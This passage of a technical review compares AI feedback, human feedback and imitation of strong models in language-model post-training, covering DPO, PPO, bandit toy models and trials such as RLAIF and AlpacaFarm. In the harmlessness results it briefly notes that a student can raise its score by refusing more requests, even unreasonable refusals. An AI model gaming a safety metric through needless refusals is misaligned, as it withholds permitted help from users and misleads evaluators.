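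Llama 7B had already been through some SFT, so its case is different. Still, both experiments found that whether preference training beats imitation can depend on the student model, even when the same strong model supplies the data. A laboratory that tested only Llama 7B would have concluded that GPT-4's feedback barely works.

### The check with reinforcement learning

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. With a separate reward model, the student generates new answers during training and might learn more from the same labels. Sharma and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

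They reused the pairs of GPT-3.5 and student answers that GPT-4 had labelled. Their best reward model agreed with GPT-4 on 84.18% of 512 held-out pairs. They then ran PPO with five combinations of learning rate and KL penalty, and in each case kept the checkpoint that the reward model scored highest. The changes in AlpacaEval win rate ranged from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 3.36. DPO had gained 14.43 points from the same labels, and SFT on GPT-4's answers about 20. (The wording could also mean that SFT beat PPO by 20 points, which would put imitation further ahead.)

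DPO produced a gain of 14 points, so the labels evidently contained enough information for a gain that large. PPO produced less than a quarter of that gain. Sharma and colleagues suspect the reason is their small computing budget, which also forced them to train a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. That seems right, because five settings are very few for an algorithm known to be sensitive to them, and all the PPO results except the best are within about one and a half standard errors of zero.

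This check is therefore weak evidence either way. It shows that PPO doesn't easily overturn the main result, at least with little tuning, but not that a well-tuned reinforcement-learning run would lose to imitation.

### How well the result holds up

Sharma and colleagues tuned SFT more than DPO. For SFT, they tried three learning rates, evaluated each run at several points and reported the best checkpoint. For DPO, they used one learning rate and one value of $\beta$ for all students, and evaluated after each of three passes through the data. Picking the best of nine noisy scores inflates a method's result more than picking the best of three. If all the checkpoints were equally good and they selected among them using the AlpacaEval prompts, this would favor SFT by about one point. The effect would be smaller in practice, because errors on the same prompts are correlated and DPO started from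 the best SFT checkpoint.

One point is not enough to explain imitation's lead of roughly six points for Mistral 7B. The fixed $\beta$ could matter more. When Liu, Liu and Cohan repeated Zephyr's training, changing $\beta$ raised its gain considerably, and some of these students might also have done better with another value. If the fixed value made DPO look weaker than it is, a better one would narrow run C's lead over run B and might turn the small differences between C and D into a small gain.

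Run D calls for particular caution because its main finding is that there was no difference. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. That covers only the choice of prompts, not the variation between training runs, which was sizeable in the Tülu 3 work. Run D could easily fail to reveal a true three-point benefit from feedback, though not one of more than ten points, like those in run B.

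The answers were short because Sharma and colleagues cut each prompt to 256 tokens and the prompt and answer together to 512, which is somewhere under 400 words of English. That is enough for most everyday questions, but it excludes long code, detailed reports and extended reasoning, where an answer can go wrong in more places and a critic might contribute more.

Sharma and colleagues trained and tested models only on single questions with single answers, judged on how well they followed the instruction. The experiments did not include long conversations, mathematics with checkable answers or safety tests. The conference version adds that alignment can have wider goals than following instructions, and that AI feedback may be a cheap way to instil safe behaviour, a suggestion their experiments do not contradict.

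The models are also old. The experiment used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and the first Claude that Anthropic released. According to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, a set of course slides that accompanies the textbook, models became reliable enough to write or judge training data with the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues' weak teacher and strong critic are on either side of that jump. The gap between them may have been unusually large, and the confound should be smaller for a developer who pairs two recent models as teacher and critic today.

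A stronger teacher may not be reliably better in pretraining. *Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of small models, reports that a student learned more in pretraining from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. In post-training, the stage that Sharma and colleagues studied, the newer Mistral Medium 3.1 did help. So the assumption behind run C seems sound for that stage, but a developer can't simply use the best available model as the teacher at every stage.

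The same developers found that distilling from a teacher that had gone through preference training was always substantially better, and that the advantage remained after the student's own preference training. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 with human feedback, so a student that imitates GPT-4 gets some of the results of preference training without going through it. Run C shows that the student may not need its own preference stage, but it gives no reason to think that GPT-4 didn't need one.

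### What Sharma and colleagues claim

The paper states its conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. The abstract says the improvement from feedback is "virtually entirely" due to the weak teacher, a caption to the main result says "partly", and the conclusion says that gains in open models "might be an artifact" of the mismatch. The cautious versions fit the evidence better. The experiment shows that a mismatch can produce a large apparent gain, and that the gain shrinks to little or nothing when the mismatch is removed. It does not measure how much of the gain in Zephyr or any other published model came from the mismatch, since their data and settings were different.

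In their discussion, Sharma and colleagues describe their claim as limited. They argue that replacing people with AI in the usual human-feedback pipeline may be a poor choice for both performance and cost, and they warn against extending the result to human feedback.

They conclude from their runs that feedback clearly beats SFT only when the pretrained student is strong enough and the critic is better than the teacher. They expect AI feedback to do well in future if two conditions hold. The pairs must contain adequate exploration, meaning that some answers are good enough to be worth reinforcing, and the critic's labels must be of high quality. A toy model in the paper illustrates the first condition with a weak student that never produces the best answers.

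The argument about cost is now weaker. Sharma and colleagues point out that a critic has to read two whole answers before choosing, which may cost more than writing one. That depends on what providers charge. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, had GPT-4o prepare both kinds of data for grade-school maths and paid $0.0023 for each SFT example and about half as much, $0.0011, for each preference label. Providers usually charge more for text that a model writes than for text it reads, so a label will often cost less than an answer when answers are long. The developer still has to pay for the answers being compared, unless the student writes them.

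### Replications and later tests

Direct replications are scarce, and no prominent study from 2025 or 2026 repeats all four runs with newer teachers, critics and students. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since the data and code are public and one DPO run takes under three hours on eight A100 graphics processors, according to the instructions on Ecosyste.ms.

Later reviews mostly cite the result instead of testing it. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) presents it as a significant critique, which suggests that the benefits of AI feedback "might stem from better data, not the RL process itself". That is a fair reading of run C, though in run B the student improved without better text. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also describes AI feedback as effectively distillation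 from a superior teacher, but counts this as an advantage because the training signal is cleaner than human labels. The two reviews largely agree about the mechanism but differ on whether it is a problem, which depends on whether the goal is to improve the student or to explain why it improved.

The paper did not stop developers from using AI feedback. Lambert lists it among the early work on the method, which he says became the default after some initial debate about whether it worked well. He also says that AI-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones for SFT. Developers thus adopted both uses of strong models, which is roughly what one would expect if imitation produces most of the gains early on and feedback still adds something later.

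In a newer, related experiment, Raghavendra and his co-authors asked how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and preference data. They did more than a thousand training runs across four tasks, using models of up to 8 billion parameters and budgets of up to 20,000 examples. Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone was best. With larger budgets, the best mixtures usually had more preference data than SFT data, often about three times as much. On summarization, helpfulness and grade-school maths, 5,000 examples with 25% SFT data did as well as 20,000 examples with 75% SFT data.

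This seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues' finding that SFT on every prompt was at least as good as a 10/90 split. The data may explain part of the conflict. Raghavendra and colleagues used either human data in both stages or synthetic data in both, but they did not always match the strength of the writers. For example, their helpfulness runs took SFT answers from one dataset and preferences from its successor, so the preference stage could have introduced better text.

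The maths runs are harder to explain away. GPT-4o prepared the data for both stages, so these runs are the closest match to run D in this later work, and more preference data still helped. The test also differed because it counted correct answers and needed no AI evaluator. Together, the two studies suggest that the balance between imitation and feedback depends a good deal on the task. Copying the strong model was enough for chat in 2023, but in maths, learning to tell good solutions from bad ones seems to add something that copying doesn't.

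*MulFeRL* (2026) includes a control similar to run C. In this method, GPT-4o comments on a student's failed attempt at a reasoning problem, the student tries again, and a program that checks answers turns successful revisions into rewards. For comparison, the researchers spent about the same amount on GPT-4o to train another student only to imitate its answers. Training with feedback worked better for both students they tried, on mathematics and on other kinds of reasoning, so access to a stronger model can't be the whole explanation for the gain.

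But the comparison changes more than the use of GPT-4o. A written comment carries far more information than a choice between two answers, and the checking program adds independent information about which answers are right. Both of the conditions that Sharma and colleagues set out are much easier to meet here, because the student can reach good answers with help and the final judgement on them is reliable.

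Imitation and feedback are more evenly matched for coding agents. In *Opera* (2026), a critic writes notes to a weaker model while it works through a long programming task, and the weaker model then trains on the record of its guided work. On software projects held out from training, this method matched distillation from the stronger model, and it did less harm to the weaker model's other abilities. Run C's central result, that imitation is at least as good as feedback, therefore holds here for coding performance but not for side effects.

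The notes did not always help, however. With the critic's help, stronger agents gained more solved tasks than weaker agents did, but they also failed more often at tasks they would otherwise have solved, possibly because they acted on its advice more readily. A critic's mistakes can evidently harm the students that are best at using its feedback, so label quality matters more as students improve.

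## Why imitation can beat preference training in theory

Imitation's strong performance against training on GPT-4's feedback is surprising because GPT-4 was also the evaluator. Preference training optimized for almost exactly what the test measured, while SFT only trained the model to reproduce GPT-4's text. Sharma and colleagues built a toy model with no language in it to explain how SFT could do as well or better.

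### A bandit with 100 actions

The toy model is a bandit problem, in which a learner picks one of a fixed set of actions and receives a reward that depends on the action. Its 100 actions, sorted from worst to best, represent the possible responses to a single prompt. A strong teacher mostly picks actions around the 80th percentile, and a weak student around the 40th.

For imitation, the student trains on 500,000 actions drawn from the teacher. That is 5,000 draws per action on average, so the student becomes a nearly perfect copy. For preference training, the researchers drew 500,000 pairs of actions from the student, labelled them using the true reward, and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward $\hat r$ to the labels. They then calculated the student's new policy, meaning its probability of picking each action, from the exact solution behind DPO:

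$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(a)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad \beta = 0.1$$

The formula multiplies each old probability by a factor that grows with the learned reward, then rescales the results to add up to one.

Preference training improved the student, but imitation earned a higher average reward. The student had tried the best actions too rarely to learn from the labels how good they were, a problem Sharma and colleagues call inadequate exploration. Bad labels and poor optimisation cannot explain the gap, since the labels came from the true reward and the researchers calculated the new policy exactly. They think preference training might overtake imitation if the student's samples included actions above the 80th percentile.

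### A three-action example

You can reproduce the effect by hand with three actions whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The student almost never picks the action with reward 2.

| Policy | Action 1 (reward 0) | Action 2 (reward 1) | Action 3 (reward 2) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Teacher, and a student that imitates it | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
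| Preference training, true reward, $\beta=1$ | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Preference training, true reward, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Preference training, action 3 never labelled, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

At $\beta=1$, the formula multiplies the student's three probabilities by $1$, $e$ and $e^2$, which gives weights of 0.60, 1.06 and 0.07. Action 3's probability grows by the largest factor, but it started so low that the action is still rare. At $\beta=0.1$, the factors are $1$, $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) and $e^{20}$ (about 485 million), and action 3 gets nearly all the probability. With the true reward, preference training beats imitation whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.27.

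Now suppose action 3 never came up in the labelled pairs and the reward model estimates its reward as 1, the same as action 2. Both actions' probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, so action 2 remains 39 times as likely as action 3. The average reward stays near 1.02, and lowering $\beta$ further does not raise it.

The guess doesn't have to be very accurate. At $\beta=0.1$, action 3 overtakes action 2 once its learned reward is higher by $0.1\times\ln 39$, or about 0.37, so an estimate of 1.4 would be enough. But a worthless action that was equally rare would also overtake action 2 if the reward model mistakenly rated it at 1.4. Sharma and colleagues doubt that developers can simply lower $\beta$ in practice, because the student then exploits errors in the learned reward more. Whether preference training beats imitation depends on whether good responses occur in the labelled data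 and whether the learned reward is reliable there.

A win rate can also rank the two methods either way, depending on how good the reference answer is. In the last row of the table, the preference-trained student nearly always picks the middling action. Against a reference answer worth 0.5, it would win almost every time, while the imitating student would win only 90% of the time despite its higher average reward. Against a reference worth 1.5, the imitating student would win 60% of the time and the preference-trained student about 2%.

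### Coverage and generalisation

Researchers in reinforcement learning use the term coverage for how well the training data represent the responses that a policy would produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure it with the largest ratio between a response's probability under that policy, $\pi$, and its probability under the policy that generated the data, $\mu$:

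$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

A large $C$ means poor coverage. In the three-action example, the best policy at $\beta=0.1$ almost always picks action 3 and the student picks it 1% of the time, so $C$ is about 100. Song and colleagues prove that preference training falls short of the best achievable result by at most order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the learned reward's average squared error on the data. When $C$ is 100, even a small average error may lead to a large shortfall.

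They also show that DPO needs better coverage than reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. DPO needs a limit on $C$ for every possible policy, while reinforcement learning needs one only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. Their proof uses three responses, one of which the reference model never produces. Because the DPO loss depends only on the gap in implied reward between two responses, the other two can both become less likely. At $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.01 in the implied reward of each can cut both probabilities by nearly 10%, and the lost probability goes to the response that nobody has judged. Reinforcement learning samples from the student during training, so its KL penalty can counter this shift. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests that a dataset fixed in advance is unlikely to provide enough coverage for the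 strongest models.

These limits matter less for language models, which don't have to learn about every response separately, as the learner in a simple bandit does, because responses share features such as clarity, accuracy and length. In a simulation, Song and colleagues gave each of 100 responses 16 numerical features and made the reward a weighted sum of them. The 10,000 labelled pairs involved only 50 of the responses, not including the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning still made the best response more likely, because the weights could be learned from the labelled responses. In a second simulation, without shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the unlabelled responses, whether they were good or bad.

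Extrapolation could also make preference training work in the three-action example. A reward model that fitted a straight line through the first two actions would predict a reward of 2 for the third, and the student would earn 2.0 without any labels for that action. (*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* includes a related theorem about logistic regression on pairs from weak models.) But if the reward model has learned that longer answers are better, the same extrapolation will produce padding.

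Preference training also depends on generalisation across prompts. With one pair per prompt, a response that the student writes 1% of the time appears for only about 2% of prompts, so the student must apply what it learns from those prompts to the rest. Imitation has to generalise too, because the test prompts are new. The bandit removes this difficulty for imitation by providing 500,000 of the teacher's choices in the same situation where the student will be tested, which probably makes imitation look better than it would in real training.

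### When judging is easier than producing

The main theoretical argument for preference training is that good answers are often easier to recognise than to write. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to how much data a model needs. In their example of a maze, a model can judge a route by knowing only whether it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, but to produce one it must know which way to turn in every cell. Their claim concerns the model that learns from the labels, whoever supplied them, whereas the earlier point was that people find judging less work than writing.

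Swamy and colleagues begin by proving that reinforcement learning through a reward model can give the same student as DPO. The proof assumes that the reward model and the student can represent exactly the same reward functions, that the student can also represent the best policies, and that training finds the exact optimum. Intuitively, a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels it learned from, and the student's new samples don't add any.

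Their experiments nevertheless found a large difference between ordinary and online DPO. They trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using about 93,000 human preference pairs. The ordinary version trained directly on those pairs. In the online version, the student wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and the student was trained with DPO on the top and bottom ones. They trained the reward model on the same human preference pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used less preference data.

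One explanation for why the two-stage method can beat DPO relies on the assumptions that the true reward is simpler than the best policy and that reward models can learn simpler functions from fewer examples. The two-stage method then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO has to search among all policies. The first assumption looks plausible for summaries, because reward models much smaller than the student picked out good summaries about as well as reward models of the student's size.

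They also tested two tasks on which the advantage should vanish if the hypothesis is right. In the first, the student wrote two-word summaries, which take hardly any planning, and online training gained only about one point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human summary. A judge would need to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could just write it out. Online training gained nothing. Both predictions were risky and came true, which supports the hypothesis. But the results could have other explanations, since two words leave little room for improvement, and a reward model can't predict from a post alone which words one person happened to choose.

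Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, explain why writing word by word makes the student's job harder, a difficulty that a bandit with one action per response leaves out. A reward model scores a finished answer. The student must choose each token according to how well the answer could turn out from there. The value of a token $y_t$ in the middle of an answer is

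$$q^*(y_t) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{q^*(s)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

where $s$ is the next token, and the value of the last token is the reward itself. The values therefore mix the reward with the reference model's writing habits, and a simple reward can lead to a complicated policy.

In one constructed task, only $k$ of $d$ features affect part of the reward. With $n$ labelled pairs, the error of a separate reward model can shrink like $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks only like $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model needs roughly a third as much data as DPO, ignoring constants. But reaching the faster rate requires a method that is hard to compute at scale, and the guarantee for a practical alternative improves much more slowly with $n$. DPO does at least as well, and can do better, if the reward model is too limited to represent the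 true reward but the student can represent the best policy.

This work compares ways of learning from preferences and doesn't include a student that copies a stronger teacher, so it can't overturn the finding that imitating GPT-4 matched or beat learning from its feedback. But it suggests that a student trained with DPO may have learned less from GPT-4's labels than it would have with well-tuned reinforcement learning.

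### Rewards against demonstrations

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem comparing imitation with learning from rewards. One learner sees $n$ correct solutions written by an expert. The other never sees the expert, but gets a reward for each of $n$ attempts by the base model, and the reward is higher if the attempt reaches the right answer sooner. Solutions can be up to $H$ tokens long. In the worst case, imitation falls short of the best expert by at least order $H/\sqrt n$, while the reward-based method falls short by at most order $H/n$. If $H$ and $n$ are both 10,000, these bounds are about 100 and 1, ignoring constants.

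In the theorem, imitation struggles because correct solutions vary widely in length and style, and the student tries to copy them all, including the slow ones. The learner trained with rewards can use them to identify which solutions are worth repeating. This result doesn't assume that judging solutions is easier than producing them.

But the theorem requires anti-concentration, which means the base model must have a reasonable chance of producing solutions that beat its own average reward by at least $\sigma\sqrt{\kappa}$. Here $\sigma$ measures how much the base model's rewards vary, and $\kappa$ measures how far the expert is from the base model. In the three-action example, treated as a one-step problem, $\sigma$ is about 0.51 and $\kappa$ is about 35. To meet the condition, the base model would sometimes have to get a reward of at least 3.4, but the best action gives only 2. The condition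 fails because the expert is so far from the base model, which makes $\kappa$ large.

Setlur and colleagues deliberately keep their expert close to the base model, and in their toy experiment the expert's solutions are the base model's own correct attempts. Their result is good evidence that learning from rewards can beat copying a somewhat better version of the same model, but it doesn't settle what happens when a small student can copy GPT-4.

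A small recent experiment shows that good demonstrations can leave little for rewards to add. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that 1,200 correct demonstrations raised a model's score on the harder part of a benchmark from 0.311 to 0.785. Reinforcement learning with an automatic answer checker then added 0.22 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero, and 0.33 points on problems unlike those in training. Most of the remaining errors were the same in every attempt at a problem. Because the algorithm learns by comparing attempts, it could learn little from these errors, much as the bandit's student learned little about actions it never tried.

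### Fresh samples during training

The bandit's pairs all come from the original student. Many real pipelines instead sample from the student again as it improves, and some collect new labels on those samples. Suppose the student in the three-action example trains with the true reward at $\beta=1$ and uses each new policy as the reference for the next round. Its probability of picking action 3 rises from 1% to 4%, 14%, 32% and 58%, and after the fourth round its average reward is 1.56, just ahead of imitation. Repetition helps only if the student already gives the good action some probability, because each round multiplies the existing probability by a factor.

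Starting from imitation would be quicker. A student that has already copied the teacher picks action 3 in 60% of cases, and one round at $\beta=1$ raises its average reward from 1.50 to 1.81. So the toy model predicts that GPT-4's feedback will still help a student that GPT-4 has taught well. In the language-model experiment, feedback added little or nothing to such a student, even though every pair included one of GPT-4's own answers. Poor exploration can explain why imitation beat feedback on a weakly taught student, but not why feedback added so little after strong teaching. A likelier cause of the second result is that the pairs were one-sided, so their labels probably carried little information.

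## Head-to-head trials of human and AI feedback

Training a student model to imitate GPT-4 can work better than training it on GPT-4's preferences, but this doesn't show whether GPT-4 could replace people as the critic. Two studies came close to a clean comparison of human and AI critics, using the same student and the same pairs of answers for both. In one, people and a language model were about equally good critics on two of the three tasks, and the language model was better on the third. In the other, people were somewhat better.

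### Google's trial on summaries and dialogue

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared human and AI critics on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation and replying harmlessly. The student was PaLM 2 XS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and the AI critic was the much larger PaLM 2 L. PaLM 2 L labelled pairs that already had human labels, about 92,000 pairs of summaries from OpenAI and more than 40,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic for each dialogue task. For each set of labels, the researchers trained a reward model the size of the student, used it to train the student with reinforcement learning, and had people judge the result.

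The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the first student to the second. The adjusted figures are estimates of what the share would be if both students' answers were equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
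| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The two kinds of feedback performed about equally well on both tasks, and neither head-to-head result differs significantly from 50%. Adjusting for length matters more in the comparison with SFT. The average summary grew from 132 characters to 161 with human feedback and 164 with AI feedback, and adjusting for this removes more than half of the advantage over SFT.

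The tie is less surprising because the AI and human labellers usually chose the same answer. With its best prompts, PaLM 2 L matched the human label on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. The summary figure is somewhat inflated because it covers only pairs on which the human labellers were confident. The two reward models were therefore trained on labels that differed on less than a third of the data.

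The trial could also have missed a small difference between the critics. When Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with a smaller AI critic, the student beat SFT 68% of the time instead of 71%. The reported p-value of 0.07 for that gap implies a standard error of roughly 1.7 points on the difference between two win rates, so the trial could easily miss a true difference of two or three points.

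AI feedback did clearly better than human feedback on harmlessness. People rated 64% of replies as harmless after SFT, 76% after human feedback and 88% after AI feedback. But a student can raise this score by refusing more requests, even when the refusals aren't sensible. The human labels also came from Anthropic's annotators, whose idea of harm may have differed from that of Google's evaluators. Judgements of harm seem to depend a good deal on who makes them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

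### Where a stronger model could enter Google's trial

The comparison between the two critics leaves little room for the stronger-teacher confound. Both arms used the same student, prompts and answers. The answers came from earlier OpenAI and Anthropic projects rather than from PaLM 2 L, so that model could influence the AI arm only through its labels.

Some smaller differences remain. PaLM 2 L gave each pair a probability, such as 60% for the first answer, so its reward model was trained on how close the choice was. The human labels recorded only which answer was preferred. On summaries, the two reward models also started from different checkpoints, because each performed better from a different one.

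The arms were also not fully independent. The researchers picked PaLM 2 L's prompts by how well its choices matched human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task, so the AI arm benefited from some human feedback. This is a minor concern, because the best prompts improved agreement by less than two points. In both arms, the researchers chose the final checkpoint partly by having a language model compare checkpoints' answers with the SFT model's. AI judgement therefore influenced the human-feedback student too, although the researchers also read a dozen examples themselves.

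The comparison with SFT is much more open to the confound. On the summary task, the SFT student had learned to imitate summaries by Reddit users. PaLM 2 L could have written its own summaries of the same 123,000 posts, but no arm of the trial trained a student to imitate PaLM 2 L's responses on any of the tasks. The 71% win rate therefore shows that PaLM 2 L's labels improved a student taught by Reddit users, but not that labelling was a better use of PaLM 2 L than writing summaries for the student to imitate.

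The smaller critic, a version of PaLM 2 XS, was the same size as the student and agreed with human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs. The student trained on its feedback still beat SFT 68% of the time, or 59% after adjusting for length, the same adjusted rate as with the large critic, PaLM 2 L. Most of the gain over SFT evidently didn't require a larger model. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) goes further and replaces human labels with a weak model's.

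In their statistical survey, Liu, Shi and Sun reasonably cite the trial as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarization and dialogue at much lower cost. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, so merely matching human feedback is a good result. The trial provides no evidence on whether AI feedback works better than imitating the same AI.

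### AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built a toolkit for simulating human feedback cheaply, and one of their experiments compared human and AI feedback. The student, LLaMA 7B, was first fine-tuned with SFT on 10,000 answers from the Alpaca dataset, written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. It then wrote two answers to each of 10,000 further prompts. Crowdworkers and GPT-4 each labelled these pairs, and each set of labels was used to train a separate student with PPO. Crowdworkers then compared these students' answers to 805 prompts with answers from text-davinci-003.

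| Training | Win rate, judged by people |
|---|---|
| SFT on 10,000 answers | 44% |
| SFT on 52,000 answers | 41% |
| PPO with human labels | 55% |
| PPO with GPT-4's labels | 50% |
| PPO with labels from a noisy simulated panel | 43% |

This design is cleaner than Google's in one respect, because the student wrote both answers in every pair. GPT-4 contributed only labels, so neither arm used a stronger model's text in the preference stage. Human labels improved on SFT by 11 points, and GPT-4's labels improved on it by about 6.

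Preference training can evidently improve a student without a stronger model in the preference stage. GPT-4 had no part in the human-label arm, so its strength can't explain the 11-point gain from human labels. More imitation of the original teacher doesn't explain the gain either, since SFT on all 52,000 Alpaca answers did no better than SFT on 10,000.

The five-point gap may not mean that people were better critics than GPT-4. It is about two standard errors if the errors in the two win rates are independent, so chance is an unlikely but not negligible explanation. A more serious problem is that the evaluators came from the same pool of workers who had labelled the training pairs. Dubois and colleagues chose the 16 of 34 workers who agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. The human-feedback student therefore learned the preferences of the pool of workers who later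 graded it. Sharma and colleagues gave AI feedback the same kind of advantage by using GPT-4 as both critic and evaluator.

In Google's trial, OpenAI's and Anthropic's annotators provided the human labels and Google's annotators gave the verdicts, so the human arm probably had no such advantage. This could explain much of the disagreement between the two trials. But the students, tasks and AI critics also differed, and two trials are too few to tell which differences mattered.

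The noisy panel shows how much label quality can matter. Dubois and colleagues combined 13 simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random to reproduce the disagreements among human annotators. The student trained on these labels with PPO scored 43%, no better than SFT. But noise can't fully explain the results, because the human labels were also far noisier than GPT-4's and still led to the better student. A single human label differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with about 10% for GPT-4. The human labels must have contained something that the human evaluators valued and GPT-4's labels lacked, even if it was only the particular tastes of those 16 workers.

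### Why comparing whole datasets misleads

Collecting both human and AI labels for the same answers is expensive. It is much easier to take one public dataset with human labels and another with AI labels, train a student on each and compare the results. Ivison and colleagues compared 14 datasets this way to find the best data, and concluded that synthetic datasets, meaning those with AI labels, generally did better than human-labelled ones.

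Models trained on the six human-labelled datasets in the table averaged 55.9 across the benchmarks. Those trained on the five AI-labelled datasets averaged 58.3, counting UltraFeedback once at its higher score. This 2.4-point difference alone does not show that AI feedback is better than human feedback.

Even if the human and AI critics had identical preferences, though, the stronger-teacher confound could produce a gap like this through the answers. HH-RLHF, the highest-scoring human-labelled dataset, consists of answers from Anthropic's 2022 assistants, while UltraFeedback includes answers from GPT-4. A student trained on the newer answers could score higher because those answers are better, and its lead would look like evidence for AI feedback.

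It is hard to say how much of the 2.4 points comes from older answers. Ivison and colleagues got similar results from UltraFeedback's strong, middle and weak groups, which is evidence against a large effect but doesn't rule one out. The datasets also differ in several other ways that could matter as much.

Two of the six human datasets come from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers chat with two anonymous models and vote for one. Training on one of these datasets cut the student's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, and training on the other cut it to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic replies. Without these two datasets, the human average rises to 57.3, and AI feedback's lead shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.0. So more than half of the apparent advantage of AI critics comes from one website's volunteers, who don't represent trained annotators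 well.

Another of the human datasets, PRM800k, contains maths solutions. Ivison and colleagues paired solutions that had the right final answer with ones that had a wrong answer, so human taste had little influence on which solution in a pair was marked as preferred.

Critics also give feedback in different formats. GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback's answers separately on several qualities, while Anthropic's annotators chose between two replies. The format could easily change the labels. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that when annotators both rated and ranked the same answers, the ratings and rankings disagreed in 60% of comparisons, for people and AI alike. Separate ratings seem to help human critics too. The student scored 58.0 with 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer, in which people rated each quality separately, almost the same as the 58.1 it scored with 158,530 pairs from Anthropic's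 HH-RLHF.

Prompts may also matter. Ivison and colleagues split UltraFeedback by prompt source, kept GPT-4 as the critic, and got averages from 56.7 to 58.9. But the subsets ranged from 811 to about 21,000 pairs, so size may explain part of the spread.

Dataset size, however, does not explain why UltraFeedback beat HH-RLHF. When the researchers cut HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback's 60,908 pairs, its score fell slightly to 57.8, which left it 3.2 points behind UltraFeedback. With the full datasets, UltraFeedback's biggest lead was 7.4 points, in instruction following. Two of the three tests in that category use an AI evaluator, which might favour a student trained on an AI critic's choices.

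The same table contains a much fairer comparison, in which the answers came from the same project. Ivison and colleagues also trained their student on AlpacaFarm's two sets of labels. The student scored 56.2 with the human labels and 56.9 with GPT-4's, which covered twice as many pairs. Changing the labeller made a difference of only 0.7 points, less than a third of the gap between the averages for human and AI datasets.

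This near-match is still weak evidence that the critics are equal, because neither dataset improved the student much over its score of 56.8 before preference training. The pairs came from a 7-billion-parameter model with fairly basic training, so a stronger student may have had little to learn from them, whichever critic judged them. The weakness of the answers probably mattered here, since poor answers can hide a real difference between critics, just as excellent ones can create the appearance of one.

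### Later trials on shared pairs

More recent work often mixes human and AI labels on the same pairs instead of asking which kind is better. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2025) collected human and AI labels for about 10,000 pairs and trained a model to predict which pairs were worth sending to people. Reward models trained on the mixture did better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, than those trained on either kind of label alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Because people and AI labeled the same answers, the source of the answers can't explain the result, so this is good evidence that people and language models make different mistakes.

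Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, looked directly for the AI critic's mistakes. A language model first labelled pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and the Reddit summary data, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. The language model had often chosen differently from people on pairs where the reward model disagreed with the label or could hardly separate the two answers. The researchers used human labels for these doubtful pairs, flipped the labels that looked most clearly wrong, and repeated the process.

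With human labels on only 6–7% of the data, the corrected dataset matched human preferences about as well as a fully human-labelled one. Students that Xu and colleagues trained with DPO on the corrected labels outperformed students trained on all the human labels, probably because the full human set contains careless choices, which the repeated filtering partly removed. The result also suggests that the AI critic's errors were concentrated in a minority of difficult pairs, which an average score for each critic would not show.

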